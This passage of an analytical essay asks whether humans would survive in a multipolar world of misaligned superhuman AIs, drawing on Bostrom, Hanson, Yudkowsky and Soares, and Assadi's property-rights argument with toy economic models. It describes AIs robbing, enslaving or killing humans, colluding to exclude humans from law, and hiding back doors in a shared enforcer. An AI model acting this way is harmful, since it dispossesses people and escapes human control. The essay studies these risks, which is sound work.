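# Would humans survive in a stable order of many powerful AIs, as bystanders, trading partners or collateral damage?

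## What would a stable order of many AIs be, and what could become of humans in it?

A stable order of many AIs is a hypothetical future in which several artificial intelligences, each far more capable than any person, share power over the world for a long time because none can defeat the others. Writers on AI risk usually call this a multipolar scenario, in contrast to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world with one decision-maker at the top. Humanity's future depends on one system's goals under a singleton, but with many systems it also depends on what they own, whom they trade with and how often they fight.

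A multipolar order is a world in which several independent AIs or AI coalitions hold power and none can dictate to the rest. In contrast, a singleton is a single agent or coalition that controls the world and has no serious rival. Under Bostrom's (2005) definition in *What is a Singleton?*, it must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that no rival could thwart would qualify.

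Counting AIs is tricky because software can copy itself. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as one AI. A million copies working toward the same goal would therefore be one AI.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals give little or no weight to human welfare, though it need not be hostile. An example would be a system that still maximises a mining firm's output long after the firm's owners lost control of it.

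Suppose five coalitions of misaligned AIs own 95% of the world's capital and do nearly all its work, including surgery and contract law. One holds most of the solar farms and chip plants, another has the shipping and the launch sites, and the other three split mining, farming and heavy industry. Any one of them would lose a war against the other four. Eight billion people still live among them and own the remaining 5%, which consists of houses, farmland and pension-fund shares. A schoolteacher in Porto, whose pupils now learn from machines, owns a flat, some shares and part of an olive grove. None of the coalitions wants to harm her or would notice if she died.

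### Bystanders, trading partners and collateral damage

The teacher might survive as a bystander, someone the AIs neither need nor target, who lives on what they leave. She might survive as a trading partner because AIs gain from trading with her. Or she might die as collateral damage, which is harm to humans as a side effect of conflict between AIs.

"Trading partner" covers two different situations. If the teacher sells her labour, her survival depends on whether she is productive enough for an hour of her work to be worth more than it costs to keep her alive for that hour. If she rents the olive grove to a coalition that wants the ground for a cable station, she need not be good at anything, but her survival depends on whether law or force makes the coalition pay the rent when it could simply take the land.

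People can have rights without having useful work, and the reverse. In Bostrom's 2014 account of multipolar outcomes, as summarised by the reading-group post *Superintelligence 17*, wages fall to the price of a machine substitute, perhaps below subsistence, while people who own capital grow very rich. Humans could also be useful but have no rights, as slaves are. In the worst case described by Wu (2022) in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, AIs enslave humans while human work has value, and afterwards don't care whether famine or disease wipes them out.

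All of these fates could occur in the same decade. The teacher might collect rent from one coalition while a cousin in the hills lives unnoticed and people in a town downstream drown when two other coalitions fight over a dam. One fate may also give way to another. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, distinguishes an early era when people and robots are productive partners from a later one when people resemble retirees choosing a country to live in.

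In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that AIs have most reason to control humans within a middle band of capability, where they are strong enough to dominate people but still want human labour or fear human resistance. Above that band, they may leave humans alone. Bales cautions that such AIs might still remake the world so drastically that the change itself is dangerous, and that an AI with no use for humans has one less reason to avoid harming them. If he is right, humans would have to get through the middle band before they could become comfortable bystanders.

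Survival, comfort and power are also separate outcomes. Bales uses "incapacitation" for losing the means to build a good life and "disenfranchisement" for losing influence over the direction of civilisation. Extinction is different from both. A bystander who has food, friends and a garden but no such influence is disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

Owning property doesn't close the gap. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how industrialists, starting from a much smaller base, overtook landowners in wealth because factories earned more than land and it was far easier to build more of them. If humans and AIs start with equal wealth, and human wealth then doubles while AI wealth grows a thousandfold, the human share of the total falls from 50% to about 0.2%. Whether humans have done well depends on whether one measures their absolute wealth or their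 share.

### What "stable" can mean

An order is stable if the division of power among the AIs lasts, whether or not they are at peace. Three different arrangements could keep the same five coalitions recognisable a century later, and some would be safer for humans than others.

One is shared law, under which the coalitions settle disputes by common rules on property and contract and join in punishing any coalition that breaks them. This arrangement is the best for bystanders and for humans who own things, provided that the rules cover humans. Under such rules, all five coalitions recognise the teacher as the owner of her grove. If the rules cover only AIs, she is still spared wars between the coalitions, but none of them has to respect her title to the grove.

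Shared law also makes it harder to tell a multipolar order from a singleton. Bostrom allowed that a universal, self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton if it were prescriptive enough to coordinate a whole world's behaviour. When someone raised this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK*, another reader replied that humanity already lives in a singleton under so broad a definition. A workable test is whether enforcement depends on the coalitions' own strength and a large enough group of them could still leave. If both are true, the order is multipolar.

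Mutual deterrence needs no common rules. Each coalition holds back because it would lose more than it could gain by attacking, much as nuclear-armed states do. The teacher is likely to be a bystander while the peace holds, but she is less secure than under law. She deters nobody, so deterrence gives no coalition a reason to leave the grove alone. Deterrence also uses a lot of resources. In a 2008 exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky warned that agents able to attack one another would devote enormous resources to defence and deterrence. Those resources include the land and energy that people live on.

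If deterrence has a one per cent chance of breaking down in any year, the chance of at least one breakdown in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A person who lives to eighty would have a better than even chance of seeing a war, and collateral damage from it would be the single event most likely to end the arrangement for humans.

The third possibility is a lasting balance with recurrent wars, in which humans would most likely become collateral damage. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on worlds with one AI and worlds with many, bases its model on multiplayer strategy games. Players expand until they meet, and then the weaker ones ally against the leader. After several rounds of diplomacy, the alliances tend to settle into two nearly equal blocs that fight for the rest of the game. The result is stable in the narrow sense that nobody wins.

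Such games are weak evidence about AIs, because the people who play them care mainly about relative power, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The essay acknowledges that AIs that want energy and matter for their own sake could stop fighting and divide what there is in proportion to their strength. Whether humans would get a share is a separate question, since they would have almost no strength.

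### From 2008 to the present debate

Hanson made an early version of the argument from law in a 1994 essay, which he quotes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that groups inside a society rarely massacre one another because each has to wonder who would be next. The question took its current form in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog. They mainly debated how fast an AI could improve itself, and discussed what happens to humans among many AIs almost in passing.

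Yet most of the later positions already appear there. On 30 November Yudkowsky described the future without a singleton as the obviously abhorrent one, in which the universe would be wasted on seizing and guarding resources. A reader answered that even "contending powers and lots of incidental casualties" would be better than any singleton, because a tyrant would eventually gain absolute power. On 9 December Hanson suggested that future agents would enforce limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, which would leave even unproductive humans enough to live on. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily coordinate to cut "legacy humans" out of their legal systems.

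Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave multipolar outcomes a single chapter in 2014, and the singleton remained the standard case for the next decade. The essay on AI monotheism gives a plausible explanation of why the singleton view dominated when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors and lost ground recently, once many laboratories were running close together. But the essay also notes that the singleton view predicts such a race, so the race is not evidence for a multipolar outcome over a singleton.

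The topic came back partly through legal scholarship. The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (June 2025) discussed trade between humans and AIs, comparative advantage and proxy wars. The article behind it, Salib and Goldstein (2026) in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes that humans grant AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that small repeated trades make peace the better strategy for both sides. The proposal is strongest while humans can still grant such rights, and it applies less directly to a world in which the AIs make the law.

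At a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge called the many-AI world "fairly underexplored" and expressed a wish to find out what it would look like in practice (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the most hopeful recent contribution, holds that the standard arguments for markets and democracy largely survive transformative AI and in several cases grow stronger.

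### Two assumptions, and a doubt

The dispute over bystanders, trade and collateral damage makes sense only if no AI wins outright. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, have a simple model of when that would hold. The leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would disable its rival for good. The rival starts later, by a certain lag, and needs time to build a defence. One AI ends up alone if

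attack time < lag + defence time.

If a rival AI is 15 days behind the leader and needs 10 days to prepare its defence, it is ready on day 25. Both AIs survive if the leader's attack takes 30 days, but the leader wins if it takes 20. For a reader who expects lags of months and attacks that take days, the worked example gives at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner. The inputs are illustrative, but they show that assuming several AIs survive means assuming either a close race or slow attacks.

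The other assumption is that most AIs do not care about humans. This allows for exceptions, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein emphasise. If each new AI has a one in ten chance of sharing human values, a singleton has a one in ten chance of being safe, whereas about a tenth of a large population of AIs would side with humans. Among twenty AIs, the chance that none would is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent.

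But that figure depends on each AI being an independent draw. Systems trained by the same methods could go wrong in the same way, in which case twenty would be little better than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one, but caution that persistent conflict could make humanity a civilian casualty. The harder and more instructive question is whether humans would survive if few or none of the AIs were friendly to them.

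Some writers doubt that an order of many AIs would last. Yudkowsky and Soares think that one AI might pull ahead through a breakthrough, or that several might fuse their minds or jointly build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, though they consider this a hard call. In 2005 Bostrom thought an eventual singleton more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and partly because technologies such as reliable lie detection would help one to form, although he counted cryptography as a factor against it. In *Superintelligence* he returned to the possibility that a multipolar world could later give way to a singleton, through a second technological leap or a treaty.

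The usual reply is that rivals can contain the leading AI by joining together, because an AI that could beat any one of them could not beat several at once unless it grew extremely fast. This is a decent argument against conquest, but it has little force against a voluntary merger, which rivals might well prefer to maintaining armaments forever. If AIs can inspect one another's minds and verify promises, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, they can maintain a shared law for a very long time, but the same ability would let them merge by building a successor that they all trust.

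If the AIs merged into a single successor, humans' position would depend on how that successor was designed. An AI that cared about people could bargain for them during the design. If no such AI took part, people would keep their property only as long as the successor happened to have a reason to let them.

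## Why might AIs that need law among themselves respect human property?

While several AIs share the world, they may have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. They need rules about who owns which mines and power stations, or they will spend their wealth guarding them. A rule that lets the strong rob one class of owner may also endanger the others. If so, humans could keep what they have even if no AI cares about them.

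### Choosing a country to retire in

Robin Hanson made the case in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked a class of undergraduates what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak ones: stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point, and compared the choice to emigrating. An emigrant wants useful work, cheap goods and little risk of robbery or murder, and doesn't choose a country because its people are feeble or because of how they answer a survey of values. A retiree cares less about the work but still wants the rest.

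People living among vastly more capable robots would be like retirees. They would have few skills to offer, so they would need the robots to respect their property. Hanson expected even a modest income to buy a comfortable life in such a rich world. The robots' other goals would hardly matter as long as the robots pursued them through trade. But Hanson added that the robots must keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. They then could not weaken the protection of a retiree's shares without weakening the protection of their own property. If they had separate laws for humans, they could drop those laws with little harm to themselves.

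The comparison with emigration explains why a retiree would want a law-abiding country, but not why that country would keep honouring the pension of a foreigner who can't vote, fight or work. Hanson comes closer to explaining this in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, which proposes strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, because doing so might undermine the system of contracts their own society depended on. Hanson also wanted to make the division between "them" and "us" less salient than other divisions. If AIs thought of all owners as one class, they would have no obvious place to stop once they started robbing some of them.

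### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi develops this worry about unravelling into a fuller argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Property rights settle who may use what in any group of economic agents, so nobody has to search for an empty house each night. They also give owners a reason to invest, because owners keep the proceeds. The argument is that AIs would want both benefits whatever their final goals. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it would weigh that option against the risks of a revolt.

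Secure property is also a focal point, a rule that agents settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. An AI can uphold the rule without liking it or humans, as long as it believes that others will stop relying on the rule once someone breaks it on a large scale. If a coalition seizes everything that humans own, the remaining owners learn that legal title won't protect them from a strong enough coalition, and each has to wonder whether it will be next. Worried owners work and invest less, so even AIs that lose nothing find less to buy. Assadi compares these AIs with Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who supported Hitler at first and became a dissident only when the persecution reached members of his own congregation.

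Assadi also argues that large societies protect property because it solves a coordination problem that AIs would share, not because humans have an instinct that machines would lack. Hunter-gatherer bands, by contrast, commonly force a successful hunter to share the kill, at first by ridicule and occasionally by murder.

An obvious objection is that humans, unlike every AI, would do no useful work. Filan raised it with Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, and Assadi answered with an example. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, with A the weakest, B middling and C the best. All of them work and own property, whereas humans own property but do not work. Now the C AIs propose to rob the humans. Filan's objection is that the A AIs can agree without fear, because a clear line separates those who do some work from those who do none.

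Assadi replies that the A AIs will eventually become idle owners, just as the humans were, because better AIs will keep arriving until nobody will pay for an A AI's work. By then, the A AIs will have helped to establish that the strong may liquidate the idle. The B AIs and then the C AIs can expect the same as better AIs replace them. Each generation that foresees its own obsolescence, the point at which its work is no longer worth its cost, therefore wants a rule that protects owners who no longer work, and humans would be the first to need it.

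This argument works only if AIs cannot avoid obsolescence by upgrading. A coalition that keeps replacing its old models with better ones that share its goals does not become obsolete, so it has no retirement to protect. Assadi answers that if AIs can keep upgrading, perhaps humans can too. Filan expects upgrading to be harder for humans, since engineers can design AIs from the start to be upgraded, and that seems right.

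For this argument to work, progress must also have no foreseeable end. Filan raised the possibility of AIs that are as efficient as physics allows. They would never become obsolete, so they could rob everyone below them without fearing the precedent. Their predecessors could foresee this, so they would gain little from setting a good example. Assadi suggested that changing fashions and new forms of business could displace even such AIs. As long as no generation can be sure that it is the last, some fear of the precedent remains, but it is weaker than the A, B and C example suggests.

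Assadi argues that a general strike could also deter C AIs that know they are safe. In Filan's version of the example, the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best AIs rob the humans, the weaker ones expect to be next, so they stop working or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs that expected robbery could destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal.

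Assadi added that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would just have to build them again. But the ability to rebuild them also weakens the threat of a strike, which deters most when the strikers are slow or expensive to replace. New workers would own nothing, and their makers could train them not to mind what had happened to the old ones.

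### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi uses Alaska as a thought experiment about precedent. Leaving out federal land, Alaska's property is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other forty-nine states have the votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere.

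In the interview, Assadi rightly called the Alaska example a hypothetical rather than evidence. Alaskans also work, vote, own guns and have relatives in other states, and nobody can remove those protections to test whether fear of precedent would be enough on its own. Filan pointed out that an Alaskan and a Californian are in much the same position, unlike a human who produces nothing and an AI that does everything important.

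Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012) uses reconstructed national accounts to give the following levels of output for the territory that became the Soviet Union, with 1913 as 100.

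| | 1917 | 1918 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 45 |
| Total output | 82 | 50 | 38 |

These figures broadly support Assadi's. Large-scale industry fell by 84 per cent from its pre-war level and agriculture by 55 per cent, although bad weather made the 1921 harvest worse. Wages fell even further than Assadi said, at least in cash. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) puts real money wages at 4 per cent of their pre-war level by the end of the war, when workers lived partly on barter.

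However, confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse, because output had already fallen by 18 per cent in 1917 and a civil war followed. Markevich and Harrison still attribute more of the disruption to confiscation than to the fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the fiercest battles, and the damage was worst in the sectors that the state nationalised. Between 1917 and 1919, the area that peasants sowed fell by a fifth in provinces where armies fought, but it also fell by 12 per cent where there was no violence. Markevich and Harrison think it likely that confiscation and rule by decree were the first cause of the disruption, though they say that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

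Mass confiscation can wreck an economy, but the Bolsheviks took mostly from people who worked. A peasant who lost any surplus grain to the state had no reason to grow more than the household ate. Humans in an AI economy would produce nothing, so taking their property would not reduce their output. They would most resemble Russia's aristocrats, whose estates were among the first targets and whose land went largely to peasant communes.

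Later events give Assadi some support. By the summer of 1918 the state was taking grain from the peasants who had gained the land. It took over large-scale industry that June, and by November 1920 state ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers. An AI that knew this history might refuse to join in robbing humans. It might instead decide that the Bolsheviks were dangerous because their programme had always targeted more than landlords, and that it could trust a coalition with a narrower target.

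### What robbery would cost the robbers

A simple model shows how much fear it would take to protect humans. Suppose total wealth is 100, of which AIs own 90 and humans 10. Yearly output is 10. Half is a 5 per cent return on property, and half is wages, which all go to AIs. The AIs discount future income at 5 per cent a year, so losing 1 a year for ever costs them 1/0.05, or 20, in today's terms.

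Robbing the humans brings in 10, once. The cost is

(output lost per year) / 0.05.

Robbery pays if the cost of lost confidence is below 10, which means that output must fall by less than 0.5 a year, or 5 per cent. If humans own only 1 per cent of all wealth, the gain from robbery is 1, and it pays only if output falls by less than 0.5 per cent.

The model can also estimate the losses from a strike and from a Soviet-style collapse. If weaker AIs earn two-fifths of all wages and a strike permanently raises their pay by 25 per cent, the best AIs lose 0.5 a year, which cancels the gain of 10 from robbing humans who own a tenth of everything. Soviet output regained its 1917 level in about 1925. Discounted at 5 per cent, the shortfall over those years equals roughly two and a half years of output, or 25 in the model. AIs that were certain to cause such a collapse would therefore lose more than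 they gained from the robbery. But if they thought the chance of collapse was below 40 per cent, they would expect to gain on average.

| What would cancel the gain from robbery | Humans own 10% | Humans own 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent fall in output | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fall in output lasting ten years | 13% | 1.3% |
| Permanent rise in weaker AIs' pay | 25% | 2.5% |
| Chance of a Soviet-scale collapse | 40% | 4% |

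Humans look much safer in the right-hand column because there is less to steal from them. That holds only if robbing them alarms AIs as much as it would if humans owned more. If AIs are a tenth as alarmed when the victims own a tenth as much, being relatively poor makes humans no safer.

The model also treats the AIs as one robber that bears all the damage. A coalition acting alone would keep all the loot and suffer only part of the damage. If it were one of five equal coalitions and bore a fifth of the damage, it would still break even if output fell by 25 per cent, so the other four would have to punish it. Assadi thinks that AIs might police one another for this reason. Filan worries that each AI might have, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans anyway, and that the first robbery would make the next one easier. Among a hundred independent AIs, the chance of at least one robbery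 is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent.

Whether AIs would respect human property therefore depends on how much robbing only humans would frighten them. A 5 per cent fall in output is small compared with Russia's, so moderate alarm would be enough to cause one. But if AIs see humans as a separate kind of owner, and can agree on a property law that covers only themselves, they may feel no alarm.

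### When the argument would hold

Assadi's argument depends on a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes far more capable than people over years rather than days. A single system that outgrew the world economy in three days would need no trading partners, and there would be nobody left whose fear would matter to it. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without new chips, at 5 to 10 per cent.

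That number draws on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. Assadi gives even odds that r has been above 1 in recent years. Assadi's final estimate is much lower because past progress also drew on growing supplies of chips and human data, which could not grow fast enough during an explosion. Someone who thought those supplies mattered little would put the chance closer to a half, and would have to give Assadi's argument about the same chance of failing.

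There must also be many types of AI, with different strengths. Identical copies that share one goal have no reason to fear one another, and if all AIs are equally strong, there is no weaker AI to attack. Humans must also bring AIs into their legal system early. Assadi expects a long period in which AIs and people work together, because AIs are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. During that time AIs would earn wages, sign contracts and buy assets under human law. By the time human labour was worthless, the AIs' own wealth would depend on the same property rights as everyone else's. Assadi thinks total expropriation is most likely when a much more powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one with which it shares no law, as in some colonial conquests.

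No system of property will restrain an AI that wants humans dead as an end in itself. Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights makes such hostility more likely, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

### What property rights for AIs would mean in law

Assadi would give rights only to AIs whose goals stay consistent from one situation to the next. In the interview, Assadi said this excluded the chatbots of the time. An AI that qualified could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares or bonds. Humans could own anything except the AIs themselves. Salib and Goldstein propose a similar set of rights, modelled on those of corporations, that also includes the right to sue. Their case, unlike Assadi's, assumes that AIs still want to buy human labour.

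If AIs kept their wages, firms would have little reason to pay for training them. Assadi answered that firms would train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, or that the law could give the developer a share. Filan noted that a firm that could train AIs to do this could probably make them do whatever it liked, and then property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi replied that the values of AIs will drift over many generations, so alignment would protect humans at first and property law would protect them later. This would work only if the law were well established before the values drifted far.

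A court must also be able to identify who holds a right, which is difficult when the holder is software that can copy itself, merge and vanish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public record would list its human owners, who would normally risk no more than their stake.

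An AI manager would hold a digital master key and could issue limited keys to other AIs, such as one for purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI signed with a valid key would bind the company, and an AI without a key could not act for the company. Managers would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because an A-corp that chose badly would lose its money and computing power and fail.

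An A-corp would make law among AIs easier to enforce, since a victim would know whom to sue and the defendant would have something to lose. But it fits less well with Assadi's argument. The AIs inside an A-corp would own nothing and could enrich themselves by cancelling the human shareholders' stakes. An A-corp would also never have to retire. It could go bankrupt, but it could keep replacing the AIs that ran it, so it would have less reason than an ageing AI to defend the rights of the retired.

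When asked for a number, Assadi gave an offhand estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that rises too fast for property law to restrain it. Assadi also puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. If most such explosions ended badly, they would account for nearly all of the estimated risk, leaving almost none for a slow, crowded world in which AIs with property robbed or killed humans anyway. Such a low estimate for that world makes sense only if an attack on humans would alarm AIs almost as much as an attack on one of their own.

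## Could AIs keep property law for themselves and leave humans out?

The fear of being robbed next would stop AIs from robbing humans only if AIs saw such a robbery as a warning to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs wouldn't see it that way. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that he is a thief. An AI could likewise rob humans and still deal honestly with other AIs.

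### Hens, dodos and mice

People have long kept strict property law among themselves without extending it to animals. A few laws protect pets and ecosystems, but only because people happen to care about them, and nobody thought the dodo owned its island. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to write laws that leave out humans in the same way. Two AIs that want to avoid a fight can agree on what each of them owns and promise not to take the other's property except by trade. They gain nothing by adding that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to defend it.

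How much AIs would learn from seeing another AI rob a human depends on how many AIs would rob humans but not AIs. Suppose that 10 AIs in every 100 would rob anyone they could. The other 90 would never rob an AI, but some of them would rob a human. If all 90 would, then seeing an AI rob a human reveals nothing new, and the chance that it would also rob AIs stays at 10 per cent. If only 5 of the 90 would, then 10 of the 15 AIs that would rob humans would also rob AIs, and the chance rises to about 67 per cent.

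| AIs that would rob humans but never AIs | Chance that an AI caught robbing humans would also rob AIs |
|---|---|
| 90 | 10% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |

The egg farmer belongs in the top row, because nearly everybody eats eggs. AIs that had spent decades earning wages and signing contracts under human law might start near the bottom, since none of them would have seen a respectable AI rob a person. That supports Assadi's case for bringing AIs into human law early. But such a taboo could also disappear without any conflict. An open vote among AIs to cancel human property titles might be enough to convince them that most of their peers would happily rob humans, and robbing humans would then stop being a bad sign about an AI.

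Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founding law puts mice in charge. The mice own most of the property, and people must obey whatever the mice "decide" by running over a board marked with options. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people would end up with almost all the power, though nobody could say when this would happen or what the new constitution would look like. The mice's ownership would not last because they could neither understand nor enforce it.

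The city is an extreme case. Its mice own most of the wealth and govern, whereas humans in a multipolar order might own a twentieth and govern nobody. Human law also protects some owners who understand it no better than a mouse does. A baby can inherit a house, and someone with advanced dementia keeps a pension, because courts make trustees look after their property. But judges were once babies and may one day have dementia, which gives them a reason to protect such owners that doesn't extend to mice. Similarly, an AI has a reason to protect helpless owners only if it expects to become slow and confused itself, by the standards of its time.

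### Reading minds and building a referee

People usually judge a business partner by past behaviour, but AIs that could inspect one another's minds would not need to. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or that two AIs could oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. Filan suggests that AIs could also simulate one another, and Assadi agrees that anyone starting a business would like to run a prospective partner through a thousand scenarios to look for fraud.

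If these methods worked perfectly, the table above would no longer matter, because an AI could check directly whether a robber would ever turn on other AIs instead of guessing from the robbery.

Assadi doubts that they would work so well. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal because one cannot prove its strength without revealing secrets, or because neither can bind its future self, which is known as a commitment problem. Neural networks are hard to read, even for the AIs that run on them, so an AI could not prove that it will keep a promise by handing over a copy of its network. A jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, might also contain a back door that one of its builders hid for later use.

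As long as AIs cannot read one another's networks, they have to judge one another by conduct, so an AI that robs humans may lose some of the other AIs' trust. This gives humans some protection even if they are the only group that does no useful work and cannot check a deal. The protection could fade, because AIs with fortunes at stake would have good reason to make themselves easier to read. Filan notes that engineers can log everything an AI learned from and examine all its neurons, which nobody can do with a person.

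Inspection would protect AI coalitions from back doors much better than it would protect humans. Suppose five coalitions build an enforcer together and one hides a back door that would let it rob the others. If each of the other four has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, and their inspections are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 per cent. But if the back door only makes the enforcer ignore thefts from humans, the coalitions have no reason to look for it. A schoolteacher asked to approve the design would have good reason to look, but no chance of finding it. Assadi concedes that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect a treaty bot. If humans are the only such party, they would bear nearly all the risk from back doors.

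A person who can't understand a design could hire an AI to inspect it, just as people hire solicitors to read contracts. This works if the inspector would lose other clients by cheating her. But it would lose no clients if AIs didn't mind a human being cheated, just as people wouldn't mind if a hen were.

Property law may not protect owners from buyers who cheat, as the history of Native American land sales shows. Under the British colonies' licensing system, buyers often followed the form of the law but rigged the process, commonly by giving the sellers free liquor, as Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers Between American Indians and the United States Government* describes. In the 1830s, Eli Shorter used debt, intimidation and identity theft to take land from Creeks who held legal title to it, according to an interview in the history blog Process about the historian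 Claudio Saunt's research.

### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Assadi's best-known answer to the gap in ability compares humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people with software and legal structures that he might not understand even after ten years of lessons, but it doesn't take his stall. Assadi told Filan that humans might be safe in the same way, as long as they and the AIs started out in the same property system. Humans would keep using the parts of the law they could understand, such as those for owning a house or buying a meal, and AIs would use more elaborate arrangements among themselves.

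Filan accepts that this shows gaps in coordination rarely amount to differences in kind, but it doesn't rule out more such differences. Language let people cooperate in ways that no other animal can, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every advance of that size. Filan also allows that several more such advances could help Assadi's case, because AIs that had made one would have to worry about AIs that made the next. The danger is that exactly one advance remains and every AI makes it, which Filan thinks is unlikely.

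However, the ice cream seller has protections that humans might lose. He does useful work, and he lives under a state that Amazon did not set up and could not defeat. A retired ice cream seller would be a closer match, since he produces nothing and understands little of corporate law. Amazon leaves his savings alone too, but the courts that protect him belong to a state whose voters mostly hope to retire themselves. The example shows that being better at coordination isn't enough to make robbery attractive, but it gives us little reason to expect the same restraint if Amazon and a few firms like it wrote the law and ran the courts.

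### Where robbery could stop

AIs that wanted to rob humans without frightening one another would need an obvious limit on whom they rob. Filan's line between those who do some work and those who do none is a poor one for any AI that expects to become obsolete, because that AI could later be robbed too. AIs could instead agree to rob only biological humans, and then no AI would ever be a target, however useless it became.

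Assadi considers a property law for AIs alone and asks why the world should split into AIs and humans, when it might as easily split into mixed coalitions, or into rival groups of AIs once humans matter less. Assadi adds that most possible divisions, even natural ones, never lead to war. This is a fair point about war, but a legislature of AIs could cancel the schoolteacher's title to her olive grove without one, by agreeing that her claim did not count.

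Filan used pigs to question whether fear of setting a precedent is a strong motive. If it is, people who expect powerful AIs should stop killing pigs, to set a better example. Filan's impression is that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how AIs will treat them, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. Pigs also have no rule against killing that humans could join, and they sometimes kill people.

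Filan objected that reciprocity played no part in the original argument, under which AIs spare the weak because of what stronger AIs might do later. That seems right, because if fear of setting a precedent were enough, it would not matter whether pigs could reciprocate. Still, humans, unlike pigs, can promise not to attack AIs, and protecting everyone who keeps such a promise is at least a possible rule for deciding whom to spare.

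In the worst case, humans are the only group that is both useless and unable to check a deal. The best remaining argument that AIs would not exclude them from property law is that new kinds of AI will keep arriving, so the oldest AIs may soon be in the same position. Those obsolete AIs would have savings to protect. Until then, humans would depend on working AIs that looked a generation ahead and cared about their own retirement, and an AI facing replacement might not choose to defend the rules.

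### Workers who expect eviction

Carl Shulman's *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008) starts from the same fear of obsolescence but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The post responds to Hanson's scenario about "ems", software copies of human brains. In it, anyone can copy a good worker, so ems multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of the hardware they run on. When a slightly better kind of em appears, its copies outbid the old ones for hardware, and the old ones face eviction, which for software means death.

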